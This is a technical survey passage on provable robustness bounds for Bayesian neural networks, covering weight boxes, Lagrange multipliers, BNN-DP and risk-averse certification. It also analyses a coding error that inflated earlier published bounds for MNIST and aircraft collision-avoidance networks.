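Berrada and colleagues reused the MNIST networks that Wicker and colleagues trained in 2020. For each of the first 500 test images, they tried to prove that the averaged prediction stays correct within an ε-ball. The baseline propagated linear bounds over the whole clipped posterior, which amounts to the 2020 check of one weight box.

The last column gives the share of images on which an attack failed, which is an upper limit on the share any method could certify. For networks with two layers, the number of hidden units counts both layers.

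| Hidden layers | Hidden units | ε | Linear bounds alone | With multipliers | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

The multipliers certified more images for every network, and in five of the six cases they closed more than half the gap between the baseline and the attack. The baseline took about 17 seconds, and the multipliers added almost nine minutes on a graphics processor.

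Averaging over the weights may explain little of this gain. The weights of the 2020 digit networks have standard deviations of only about 10⁻⁵, according to Batten and colleagues' figures, so all the networks in the clipped posterior are nearly the same. Most of the gain probably comes from handling the range of inputs better, which ordinary Lagrange multipliers already do for fixed networks.

The limits on each layer mattered even more than the multipliers. When Berrada and colleagues used IBP for these limits instead of linear bounds, the multipliers certified between 19.6% and 65.2% of images. For all six networks, linear bounds without multipliers certified more images in a small fraction of the time.

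### Low confidence on unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on digits should not be confident when given a letter. A detector can use this idea by flagging an image as unfamiliar if its highest class probability is below a threshold. An attacker might try to change an unfamiliar image slightly so that the classifier becomes confident. An upper bound on every class probability, valid throughout the ε-ball around the image, limits how confident the classifier can become.

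Berrada and colleagues measured the detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUC uses the certified upper bound for each unfamiliar image, while the attacked AUC uses the highest confidence that an attack could find. For the digit network with two layers of 128 units, the unfamiliar images came from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters:

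| ε | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, with multipliers | Attacked AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% |
| 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |

A detector that ignores the image and guesses at random has an AUC of 50% under any attack, so the certificates with multipliers are useful at ε = 0.01, barely useful at 0.03 and not useful at 0.05. The true worst-case AUC must lie between the guaranteed and attacked figures. The attacked figures look too high, because they rise with ε even though a larger ball can only help the attacker. The attack must therefore have missed some of the worst inputs.

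Bound propagation took about 40 seconds per image, and the multipliers took slightly less, on one or two processor cores. With IBP instead of the slower bounds, the whole calculation took 14 to 19 seconds. The guaranteed AUC was almost the same or slightly better (67.5%, 54.5% and 36.0%), unlike in the robustness test.

Dropout needs no clipping because switching off a unit changes the weights by a bounded amount. Berrada and colleagues tested convolutional networks with dropout in one layer, the largest with about half a million weights. Bound propagation alone gave a guaranteed AUC of zero for all of them. The multipliers raised it to between 3.1% and 29.8%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

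They tested the exponential term on a digit network with fixed weights and noise of at most 0.04 per pixel. The guaranteed AUC was 5.4% with bound propagation, 5.6% with linear functions and 23.2% with the exponential term, which added almost 13 minutes per image. They set σ to 0.1, but σ = 0.04 could have given a tighter bound and would also have been valid, because any zero-mean noise within ±0.04 meets the condition on the tails with that value.

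## 2023: Two ways to bound the averaged prediction

Berrada and colleagues had to clip the posterior to bound the averaged prediction, so their guarantee did not cover the original posterior. In 2023, two methods avoided clipping. Wicker and colleagues extended the weight boxes of 2020 to averaged predictions, and Adams and colleagues averaged over the weights one layer at a time. Both bounds are sound for an unclipped Gaussian posterior, but the bound from Wicker and colleagues is useful only if the boxes hold most of the posterior mass, which is hard to achieve with many weights.

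### Worst outputs, weighted by mass

For P_safe, a weight box counts only if every network in it is safe. An average needs no such test, because a few bad networks only lower it. Wicker and colleagues therefore keep every box they draw. For each box J_i, interval or linear bounds give a number p_i such that the probability of class c is at least p_i for all inputs in T and all weights in the box. Nothing is known about the networks outside the boxes, so the bound assumes the worst possible value for them, which is zero for a class probability. If the boxes do not overlap, the averaged probability of c is, everywhere in T, at least

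Σ P(J_i) · p_i + 0 · (1 − Σ P(J_i)).

If the boxes hold 0.9 of the posterior and every network in them gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.8, the bound is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The 2020 inequality gives the same result, but the new formula also allows the minimum probability to differ between boxes. For three boxes with posterior masses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and minimum probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the bound is 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.69. The third box adds 0.03 even though it may contain networks that misclassify the input.

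The upper bound uses the highest probability in each box and, like the formula for clipped posteriors, a probability of 1 outside the boxes.

Overlapping boxes need a correction, as they do for P_safe. The lower bound remains valid if, for each pair of boxes, we subtract the shared mass times the smaller of the two worst probabilities. For example, two boxes with mass 0.4 each, a shared mass of 0.1 and worst probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 give a lower bound of 0.36 + 0.28 − 0.07 = 0.57.

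A classifier's decision is robust if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. A lower bound above 0.5 is enough, because the probabilities sum to 1. Wicker and colleagues also cover decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a missed case of pneumonia has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If p is the averaged probability of pneumonia, the expected loss is 9p for the answer "healthy" and 1 − p for the answer "pneumonia", so the system should report pneumonia when p exceeds 0.1. A lower bound on p above 0.1 over all of T then proves that the system will report pneumonia after any permitted change to the image.

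The formula also implies that no decision can be certified unless the boxes hold more than half of the posterior mass. If they hold a share m, the lower bound for any class is at most m and the upper bound is at least 1 − m. The gap between a class's two bounds is never smaller than the uncovered mass, 1 − m.

### Regression needs a different decision rule

In regression, the same formula uses the output itself instead of a class probability. Wicker and colleagues say only that the bound "follows similarly", but with Gaussian weights the output can be any number. The worst value outside the boxes is then infinite, so leaving out any posterior mass makes the bound infinite too. The formula works only if the boxes cover the whole posterior, which is possible for a clipped posterior or a list of weight vectors from HMC.

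The appendix to the preprint gives a valid bound on the median output. The median is the best decision when the loss is the absolute error rather than the squared error. Suppose three boxes each hold 0.3 of the posterior, and their networks output at least 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Only networks in the first box or the uncovered 0.1 could output less than 2, and these make up 0.4 of the posterior. The median is therefore at least 2 everywhere in T, even if the uncovered networks have enormous outputs. This method works only if the boxes hold more than half of the posterior, and it does not bound the mean.

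### Proving that a network stays unsure

Wicker and colleagues, like Berrada and colleagues, use upper bounds to certify low confidence on unfamiliar images. They pick a threshold and try to prove that each class's averaged probability stays below it throughout the ε-ball around the image.

They trained their digit classifier, which had one hidden layer of 128 units, with the robust likelihood. On 1,000 images of clothing, its averaged confidence never exceeded about 0.25. They report that with a threshold of 0.4, the guarantee held up to ε = 0.06 and had disappeared by ε = 0.10.

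The traffic-sign network had only two classes, so its highest class probability could never be below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.55 and ε = 2/255, the paper reports certificates for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. But a classifier that assigned each class a probability of 0.5 for every image would always pass this test. The network was also inaccurate on ordinary signs, so some of its uncertainty on strange images may reflect its generally poor performance. The result would mean more if most familiar signs could also be certified as correctly classified, but only about half were.

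### Published bounds that do not match the formula

The 2023 collision-avoidance system consists of 40 networks that advise an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. Wicker and colleagues bounded the averaged probabilities on a coarse grid of encounters. For variational inference, the upper and lower bounds were 0.08 apart on average and about 0.16 at most. For HMC, the gap averaged 0.11 and reached 0.72, but the lower bounds were higher on average. Wicker and colleagues suggest that HMC's wide gaps come from regions with little training data, where its networks disagree more.

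The figures for variational inference cannot come from the formula with the stated settings. A gap of 0.08 requires boxes that hold at least 92% of the posterior. Each network has about 1,255 weights, and the program drew five boxes with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations. Even if all five were optimally placed without overlapping, together they would hold less than a millionth of the posterior, so the gap should have been almost 1 for every encounter. The same calculation rules out the preprint's P_safe results for this system, which put 74% of 1.8 million input sets above 0.98.

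For the digit and traffic-sign networks, which have about 102,000 and 471,000 weights, the boxes hold less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the posterior. The certificates of uncertainty described above have the same problem. The program may have treated the sampled boxes as the whole posterior, which would produce gaps this narrow. An error like the one Batten and colleagues found in the 2020 code could also explain the decision figures. Until someone recomputes the figures, they are better read as estimates than as proofs. HMC avoids this problem if the program checks every vector on the list, because no mass is then left uncovered.

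The version Wicker and colleagues published in 2024 adds experiments, mostly presented as graphs. One set uses chest X-rays, with and without pneumonia, at resolutions from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels. The network had four layers, two of them convolutional, and was trained with the robust likelihood. The lower bounds fell sharply as the resolution rose but were still informative at 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 inputs. At 224 by 224, the method could not certify uncertainty on any unfamiliar image.

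For those tests, Wicker and colleagues gave the X-ray network images of digits and clothing and required every class probability to stay below 0.8. At very small ε, they could certify uncertainty for many more digits than pictures of clothing. For a three-class traffic-sign network, the unfamiliar images were American signs, nonsense signs and random noise. They conclude that a posterior's predictions can be provably uncertain on noise but not on images with more structure. Testing a detector only on noise would therefore overstate how well it works.

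In the 2024 collision-avoidance tests, more samples and wider boxes consistently raised the lower bounds. HMC needed many more samples than variational inference because each HMC vector adds only a small fixed share of the mass. For example, if a program checks 50 of 100 HMC vectors, the lower bound on a class probability can't exceed 0.5.

### Layers as time steps

Adams and colleagues' method, BNN-DP, treats a Bayesian neural network as a random system instead of using boxes of weights. The values of the hidden units are the state, the layers are the time steps, and each layer's random weights are the noise. The average output can then be computed backwards, like the reach-avoid probability of a controlled system.

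Let z be the vector of values that enter a layer, and let h be the quantity to average: the output itself in regression, or a softmax probability in classification. For a network with K hidden layers, the value function V_K(z) is the average of h if the last layer receives z. The earlier functions follow from

V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k( ReLU(W_{k−1} z + b_{k−1}) ) ],

where the average covers only the weights W_{k−1} and biases b_{k−1} of one layer. At the input, V_0(x) is the averaged prediction for x. Each V_k is an ordinary function with no randomness left in it, so the method can replace it with simpler functions that lie above and below it. Averages preserve the order of two functions, so the bounds remain valid at every step back towards the input.

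The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent. Suppose a network computes v · ReLU(ux), and the posterior gives the pairs (u, v) = (1, 1) and (3, 3) probability 1/2 each. At x = 1 the outputs are 1 and 9, so the average is 5. The recursion averages over v and then over u, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, because it also counts the combinations (1, 3) and (3, 1).

Gaussian variational inference usually makes the layers independent. BNN-DP allows weights that feed the same unit to be correlated. For correlated layers, Adams and colleagues suggest dividing the space of the correlated weights, which would bring back some of the difficulty of weight boxes. For HMC, one can instead bound the average of a finite list of fixed networks.

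### One step through a ReLU layer

As an example, take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

y = v · ReLU(ux + b)

Let u, b and v be independent Gaussians with means 1, 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let T be the interval from −1 to 1.

The recursion starts at the output. If the hidden unit has the value z, the average output is V_1(z) = 2z. The spread of v does not affect this average, because the output is linear in v.

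For a fixed x, the sum ux + b is Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation r = ½√(x² + 1). The mean of a Gaussian after ReLU has a known formula, so

V_0(x) = 2 · [ x Φ(x/r) + r φ(x/r) ],

where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and its cumulative distribution. This gives 0.050 at x = −1, 0.399 at x = 0 and 2.050 at x = 1.

Adams and colleagues prove that the mean of the ReLU output is a convex function of the layer's input, which means that it curves upwards. Any tangent therefore lies below it, and a straight line between two of its points lies above it over the stretch between them. The tangent at x = −1 and the line from x = −1 to x = 1 give

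0.050 + 0.054(x + 1) ≤ V_0(x) ≤ 1.050 + x.

The average output on T is thus between 0.050 and 2.050, and these bounds are exact in this example. A weight box that extends three standard deviations from the mean lets u reach 2.5, b reach 1.5 and v reach 3.5. Its bounds on the output are 0 and 3.5 × 4 = 14, because all three weights can take their worst values together. BNN-DP instead averages over the weights before it searches for the worst input.

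With many inputs, a straight line no longer works as the upper bound, and a surface through every corner of T would have far too many points. Adams and colleagues instead use the fact that the mean after ReLU is also jointly convex in the mean and standard deviation of the sum before ReLU. They fit a plane above this function and replace the standard deviation with a linear upper limit, and both steps loosen the bound.

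### Deeper networks

With two or more hidden layers, the method has to find linear bounds for curved value functions over an unbounded range of hidden values. A single pair of linear functions would be far too loose, so Adams and colleagues divide the range into regions and use a different pair in each, which makes the bounds piecewise linear. For each region, the backward step then needs the probability that the hidden values land there and their average contribution when they do. Both have formulas or simple bounds for Gaussian sums.

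At least one region always extends to infinity, but it contributes a finite amount because the Gaussian density falls much faster than a linear function grows. For example, all values above 5 add only 0.0000015 to the mean of a standard normal variable. In contrast, the regression formula for weight boxes has no finite bound for the part outside the boxes.

Softmax requires one more approximation, in which the program divides the possible class scores into boxes, finds the lowest and highest class probability in each, and weights them by the probability that the scores land there. This applies the weight-box formula in a much smaller space, since a digit classifier with 128 hidden units has about 102,000 weights but only ten scores. A box extending four standard deviations on each side of the mean holds 99.9% of the probability for ten independent scores, 99.2% for 128 independent hidden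 values, and only 0.16% for 102,000 independent weights.

Dividing the regions further gives tighter bounds, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. In almost all their experiments, Adams and colleagues used just two regions per hidden layer, one main box and everything outside it. The time for the rest of the calculation grows polynomially with the depth and width of the network.

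### How BNN-DP compares with multipliers

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with the multiplier method of Berrada and colleagues on fully connected networks. The regression tasks included a noisy sine curve with two inputs and Kin8nm, a dataset on an eight-link robot arm. The table gives the width of the certified range for the average output, so smaller is better. The multiplier results are for posteriors clipped at three standard deviations.

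| Hidden layers, 256 units each | ε | Sine, BNN-DP | Sine, multipliers | Robot arm, BNN-DP | Robot arm, multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 1.2 | 0.040 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 92.1 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 2,882 | 69.5 | 21.9 million |

With one hidden layer, BNN-DP's range barely depended on the number of units or on how uncertain the posterior was, because the only approximation is the one in the ReLU example. With three layers, its range was in some cases thousands of times narrower than the range from the multiplier method, but a range of 14 is still too wide to be useful for a sine curve. The two methods had similar run times.

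For classifiers, Adams and colleagues measured the largest ε at which they could prove that the averaged decision stays the same, averaged over 100 test images:

| Network | BNN-DP | Multipliers, clipped at 5 | Multipliers, clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 units | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 64 units | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 layer of 512 units | 0.0092 | 0.0044 | 0.0048 |
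| Fashion-MNIST, 3 layers of 64 units | 0.0015 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 convolutional layer and 1 layer of 64 units | 0.00065 | 0.00112 | 0.00122 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 0.00021 |

Adams and colleagues report that BNN-DP improves the certified lower bound on Fashion-MNIST by an average of 93% and runs about a thousand times faster. The rounded figures for their eight fully connected networks give smaller improvements, about 86% compared with clipping at five standard deviations and 69% compared with clipping at three. The timings in their tables show speed-ups of roughly 35 to 150 times. Much of the speed-up comes from how softmax is handled, since BNN-DP bounds it with intervals while the multiplier method solves a difficult optimisation problem.

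The multipliers certified larger changes for convolutional networks, but only for the clipped posteriors. Neither method gives useful protection in these cases, because the average certified change is smaller than one step in pixel value in a standard image file.

### One sampled network or the average?

BNN-DP is usually the better tool for bounding the averaged decision of a fully connected network with Gaussian weights, but it can't bound P_safe. Weight boxes can bound both. The choice between decision robustness and P_safe should depend on whether the system averages its networks, not on how serious a mistake would be. Wicker and colleagues, however, chose decision robustness for the X-rays because diagnosis is safety-critical.

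An averaged probability of 0.5 can mean that every network predicts about 0.5, or that half predict one class with near certainty and half predict the other. In the first case, the input may be ambiguous, and more training data would not help. In the second, the training data did not determine the answer. An upper bound on the averaged probability certifies low confidence in both cases but does not distinguish between them. It also does not protect a system that draws a single network, because that network may be completely confident.

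In the appendix to their 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues recommend detecting disagreement by showing that P_safe is low for every class, so that no class wins across most of the posterior. This works if T is a single input. For a larger T, P_safe can be low even if the networks agree on every input. If they all have the same boundary between two classes and it runs through T, no network assigns one class to the whole of T, so P_safe is zero for both classes.

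Many systems can avoid choosing between the two kinds of approximation by drawing a list of networks once and storing it. As with a list from HMC, one can then bound both the average and P_safe for that list, without leaving any mass uncovered or assuming that layers are independent. However, an attacker who obtains the list can search for inputs that cause errors in exactly those networks.

### Fairness and the worst networks

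The same bounds can certify properties other than resistance to attack, such as individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar results. For one loan applicant, T could contain every application that differs from theirs only in sex and slightly in income, and S could contain all scores within 0.05 of the applicant's own. If the lender averages the networks' scores, upper and lower bounds on the average can prove that all these applicants receive nearly the same score. To keep the bounds within a range of 0.10, the weight boxes would need to hold at least 90% of the posterior, because uncovered mass widens the bounds. A guarantee for everyone, rather than for this one applicant, would have to cover all possible applications.

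Wicker and colleagues list individual fairness among the specifications their 2024 framework can express, and cite a 2023 paper by Doherty and others on individual fairness in Bayesian neural networks. They do not test this specification in their own experiments.

An average can also hide a few very bad networks. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. It scores a classifier by the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct one, so −1 is a confident correct answer and 1 is a confident mistake. Suppose 90% of outcomes score −0.9 and 10% score 0.9. The overall average is −0.72, but the average over the worst fifth is 0, and over the worst tenth it is 0.9.

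On Fashion-MNIST with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the overall average was −0.19. Over the worst half of the outcomes it was 0.44, and over the worst quarter 0.89, each with an error margin of 0.1. So the network made confident mistakes in about a quarter of the draws, despite its reassuring average. On MNIST, the average was below −0.98 even over the worst quarter, for all three types of change tested (noise, rotation and contrast).

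These bounds are statistical and average over random inputs as well as random weights. Zhang and colleagues report a range of 0.1 on MNIST in 4.1 seconds, compared with 1.572 in 25 seconds for BNN-DP, on a scale 2 wide. But they choose the width of their range in advance and draw enough samples to reach it, while BNN-DP has to cover the worst input in T. A tiny set of adversarial inputs would hardly change their average, even if every network failed on those inputs.

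A smaller α also requires more samples, because fewer draws fall into the worst share. For an error margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence, Zhang and colleagues calculate that MNIST requires 2,520 samples for the overall average and 38,844 for the worst quarter. The guarantee assumes independent samples, so each sample should pair a new network with a new input. They describe combining a group of inputs with a group of networks, but testing every combination would reuse both and make the stated confidence too high.

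## 2024–2026: A coding error, its correction and tighter bounds

Judging by the published figures, the weight-box method worked very well. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues reported lower bounds on P_safe of 0.9701 to 0.9999 for four collision-avoidance specifications. Their network had 512 hidden units and about 7,200 weights, and chose between nine pieces of advice to the pilot. Two specifications required it to recommend a descent or a climb everywhere in a region, and the other two required it never to do so.

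The results for handwritten digits looked just as good. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, more than half of 100 test images had a bound above 0.9. With 512 units per layer, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

In 2024, Batten and colleagues found that the code behind these figures combined the boxes incorrectly, which made the bounds too high. They corrected the code, reran the digit tests and proposed two better ways of choosing the boxes.

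### Adding before multiplying

To find the total mass of several boxes that do not overlap, one multiplies the interval masses across all the weights for each box, then adds the results. The code reversed this order. For each weight, it combined the intervals from all the boxes and found their total mass, then multiplied these totals across the weights.

Two independent standard normal weights and the boxes [0, 0.5] × [1, 2] and [1, 2] × [0, 0.5] illustrate the error. The interval from 0 to 0.5 has mass 0.1915, and the interval from 1 to 2 has mass 0.1359. Each box has mass 0.1915 × 0.1359 = 0.026, so the two together have mass 0.052. The faulty code would first add the interval masses for each weight, getting 0.3274 both times, and then multiply the two sums to get 0.107, about twice the true mass.

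The extra mass comes from the squares [0, 0.5]² and [1, 2]², which lie outside both boxes and contain the networks that combine a first weight from one box with a second weight from the other. In the earlier two-weight network, whose output must not exceed 1, both boxes are safe, but the code would also count the networks in [1, 2]² as safe, even though their outputs can be as high as 4.

N boxes and n weights can give Nⁿ such combinations, and the algorithm has checked only N of them. Suppose 2,000 boxes with a half-width of two standard deviations pass for the collision-avoidance network. For each weight, the 2,000 intervals together cover almost the whole distribution, so the faulty calculation gives about 0.999. The true mass of all the boxes is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Wicker and colleagues do not list the half-widths alongside their results, but the two specifications they tested with 2,000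 draws both had a published bound of 0.9999.

The error cannot make a bound too low, because the region the code measures contains all the boxes. The error has no effect if only one box passes.

It may also explain why the digit bounds agreed so well with sampling. Once enough boxes pass, the faulty result is close to 1 whatever their true mass. The sampled networks were also nearly identical, so for many images almost all of them would have been safe. The bound and the sampling estimate would then both be close to 1, even if the boxes covered almost none of the posterior.

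Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning researchers to check this part of the code, without hinting that it might contain an error, and both found the same one. Batten and colleagues describe the 2020 method as correct but wrongly implemented. The formula in the 2020 paper does multiply before it adds, but the paper says overlaps are removed by merging the boxes "iteratively over each dimension", which is close to what the code does. The mistake may therefore have begun with the design of that step.

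### The corrected digit results

When each pixel could change by up to 0.001, the corrected code gave an average bound of 72% for two layers of 256 units, 22% for two layers of 512 and zero for two layers of 1,024. With changes of up to 0.025, the averages for a single layer of 128, 256 or 512 units were 26%, 22% and 10%. If anything, these figures overstate the original method's performance, because Batten and colleagues searched for the best half-width and used linear bounds, while the original digit tests used IBP.

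Wicker and colleagues had written that their method could certify networks with millions of weights. The only digit network of that size, with two layers of 1,024 units and about 1.9 million weights, is the one whose corrected bound is zero. (Berrada and colleagues counted the units of both layers together for what seem to be the same networks. If they were right, each layer is half as wide and the largest network has about 670,000 weights.)

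Batten and colleagues did not rerun the collision-avoidance tests, so the size of the error there is unknown. For a network of this size, a box around a sampled weight vector needs a half-width of about 6.5 standard deviations to contain 97% of the posterior on average. The four published bounds could be roughly right if boxes that wide passed the check, but they are not reliable until recomputed.

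In their work on the method since the 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues have not addressed the error. In 2024, they cited Batten and colleagues as related work without mentioning the error. By then they had replaced the merging step with the Bonferroni correction, so their newer results do not necessarily contain the same mistake.

One of the 2024 results uses a single box, so it can't contain the coding error. For a collision-avoidance network trained with the robust likelihood, one sampled box gave an average lower bound of about 0.8. With about 1,255 weights, this requires a half-width of at least about 5.3 standard deviations. Boxes that wide can evidently pass verification when the network is small and was trained to be easy to verify.

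### Why the bounds are all or nothing

Batten and colleagues point out that a box extending three standard deviations (λ = 3) either side of the mean for each of 1,000 weights holds less than 8% of the posterior. To hold 95%, the box must extend about 4.05 standard deviations either side for 1,000 weights, or about 5.45 for a million.

Close to the required width, however, the mass changes very abruptly. These are the figures for a box around the mean of the smallest digit network, which has about 102,000 weights:

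| Half-width (standard deviations) | Posterior mass of the box |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 4 | 0.002 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 5.5 | 0.996 |

The bound is practically zero if the widest box that passes has a half-width of 4, but almost 1 if a half-width of 5.5 passes. Few images fall in between. For the network with one layer of 256 units, Batten and colleagues found that 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

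The corrected averages show the same pattern. Batten and colleagues appear to have used 50 test images, so each image with a bound of 1 adds two percentage points to the average. All six corrected averages are multiples of two. An average of 26% therefore probably means that 13 images had a bound of almost exactly 1 and the other 37 almost exactly 0. It does not mean that about a quarter of the networks are provably safe for a typical image.

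The harder problem is getting such a wide box to pass, and the difficulty depends on how many inputs each unit has. If a hidden unit reads 784 equally bright pixels and all its weights have the same standard deviation, most of the changes to the weights in a random draw cancel out. The spread of the unit's sum therefore grows only with the square root of the number of inputs (√784 = 28). In the worst corner of the box, all 784 weights move in the harmful direction together. With a half-width of 5 standard deviations, this moves the sum by 5 × 28 = 140 of its own standard deviations, whereas a random draw moves it by more than five only about once in 1.7 million draws.

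The check must therefore succeed even for networks that would practically never be drawn. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the worst-case movement but raises the actual spread by only 41%. Batten and colleagues suggest replacing bound propagation with tighter verification methods. That would remove some of the looseness, but the box would still contain the extreme networks, and no method can certify a box that contains an unsafe network.

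A round region of weights would reduce the worst-case movement of a unit's sum. For example, one could require each unit's vector of 784 weights to lie within a Euclidean distance of 31 standard deviations from its mean. For 128 such units, this region would hold more than 99% of the probability, and the worst-case movement would fall from 140 standard deviations to 31. However, interval and linear bounds would need adapting to round regions.

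### Posteriors that hardly vary

The digit networks of 2020 have weights with standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵. If a hidden unit receives 784 pixels of brightness 0.5, its sum varies by only about 0.00014 from one sampled network to another. One can object that such a posterior barely differs from a single deterministic network. Its networks nearly all pass or nearly all fail together, so P_safe mostly indicates whether the network at the posterior mean is safe, which an ordinary verifier could check with much less computation.

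There is also good reason to think these posteriors are much too narrow. Some pixels at the edge of the MNIST images are black in every training image. The weights that multiply those pixels have no effect on the likelihood, so their exact posterior is the same as their prior. Fully converged variational inference would give the same result. The prior standard deviation was 1 in the networks that Batten and colleagues trained, and they describe the 2020 networks as similar in this respect. If the figure of 10⁻⁵ also holds for the edge weights, it understates their uncertainty by a factor of 100,000.

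This matters for certification because the input set T allows an attacker to brighten those edge pixels. A posterior that represented the uncertainty correctly would include many networks whose outputs change sharply when those pixels brighten. It would probably have a lower P_safe and would certainly be harder to certify with boxes.

Batten and colleagues respond to part of the objection by training two networks with standard deviations of about 10⁻³. The new networks also resisted attacks better. Under a PGD attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.05, they classified 70% and 54% of the images correctly, compared with at most 42% for the 2020 networks. The wider posterior may not be the only cause of this improvement, because five of the six 2020 networks have more units per layer than either of the new ones.

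Useful bounds are evidently possible for posteriors 100 times wider than those of 2020, but their standard deviation of 10⁻³ is still only a thousandth of the prior's. Some later work has used narrower posteriors again. The federated classifiers of Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, had standard deviations of 10⁻⁵.

### The 1.8 million collision-avoidance cases

The largest set of published bounds comes from the 2023 preprint. Wicker and colleagues divided the whole input space of a collision-avoidance system into about 1.8 million small boxes. For each one, they bounded the probability that a sampled network gives the right advice everywhere in it. They called a case safe if P_safe was certainly above 0.98, and unsafe if it was certainly below 0.05:

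| Correct advice | Certified safe | Certified unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 77.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Weak left | 79.3% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Weak right | 79.7% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Strong left | 53.4% | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| Strong right | 55.0% | 37.0% | 7.9% |
| All cases | 74.0% | 20.6% | 5.9% |

They suggest that regulators could use such a report to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. They also point out that the system makes many decisions that are correct but not robust, which its 92% accuracy does not reflect, and that it needs more training data on sharp turns.

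These figures, like the decision bounds for this system, can't be right for the stated settings, because the five boxes together hold less than a millionth of the posterior. The "unsafe" results can't be right either, since proving that P_safe is below 0.05 would require unsafe boxes that hold more than 95% of the posterior. A correct calculation would have left all 1.8 million cases undecided. According to the preprint's introduction, the networks have about 5,000 weights, which would make the boxes' mass even smaller.

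The error in the 2020 code is too small to explain the figures. Even if all five boxes passed, combining their intervals separately for each weight would give only about 0.09 on average, which is also too little to explain the narrow gaps in the decision bounds. The appendix doesn't explain the figures either. It describes the Bonferroni correction for overlaps, but no correction for overlaps can make five boxes with so little mass add up to 0.98.

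The program may have divided by the total mass of the five boxes, or given each box a weight of one fifth. With equal weights, "above 0.98" would mean that all five boxes passed, and "below 0.05" that the program proved all five unsafe. This would also fit the small number of undecided cases, but it is a guess that would need to be checked against the code that produced the table.

If the guess is right, the table's estimates come from very small samples. Five passes out of five rule out only values of P_safe below about 0.55, with 95% confidence, so they do not support any claim that P_safe exceeds 0.98. The pattern may still be informative, since the program tested the same number of boxes in every case and the sharp turns did much worse than the other advice.

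In the published 2024 version, Wicker and colleagues replaced the table with bounds averaged over 1,000 test inputs and showed how the bounds change with the half-width and the number of samples.

### Growing a box until it fails

The 2020 algorithm uses the same half-width for every image. Because the mass rises so steeply, a half-width that is slightly too small gives a bound near zero, and one that is slightly too large makes the check fail. The best value also differs from image to image. Batten and colleagues therefore let the algorithm find it. Their first method, pure iterative expansion (PIE), works as follows:

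1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and build a small box around it, with half-width λ.
2. Check the box with linear bounds.
3. If it passes, widen it to 2λ, then 3λ and so on, checking it each time.
4. When a box fails, keep the last one that passed and draw a new weight vector.

For the same draws and the same λ, PIE's result can never be worse than the 2020 algorithm's, because the first box PIE checks is the one the 2020 algorithm would check. On the digit networks, the bound stayed close to zero for the first seven steps and reached its maximum after at most 13.

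Most of these checks add nothing to the final bound. A binary search over widths could find a similar box in about four checks. Starting from the posterior mean would also help, because a box around it can hold the same mass as a wider box around a sampled vector. With posteriors this narrow, the network at the mean should be about as safe as a sampled one.

### Using the gradient

Widening a box equally on all sides leaves out safe weights, because raising one weight may push the output towards the edge of S while lowering it moves the output away. The second method, gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE), stretches the box further in the safer direction.

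Suppose S requires a·y ≥ b. At the sampled weights and the centre of T, the program computes the derivative of a·f_w(x) with respect to each weight. If the derivative is positive, raising the weight makes the network safer, so the interval extends upwards by (1 + ρ)λ standard deviations and downwards by λ. If it is negative, the two distances are swapped. If it is zero, the interval extends by (1 + ρ)λ in both directions. Zero derivatives are common in ReLU networks, because a weight that feeds an inactive unit has no effect on the output. The program then multiplies both distances by 2, 3 and so on, as in PIE.

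In the two-weight example, suppose the program draws (0.5, 0.5). PIE can widen the box to [0, 1]², which has mass 0.117 and gives an output of exactly 1 at its upper right corner. Raising either weight brings the output closer to the limit, so GIE extends the box further below the centre than above it. With ρ = 1, it reaches [−0.5, 1]², which has mass 0.284, and with ρ = 4, it reaches [−2, 1]², which has mass 0.670. All three boxes pass with interval bounds.

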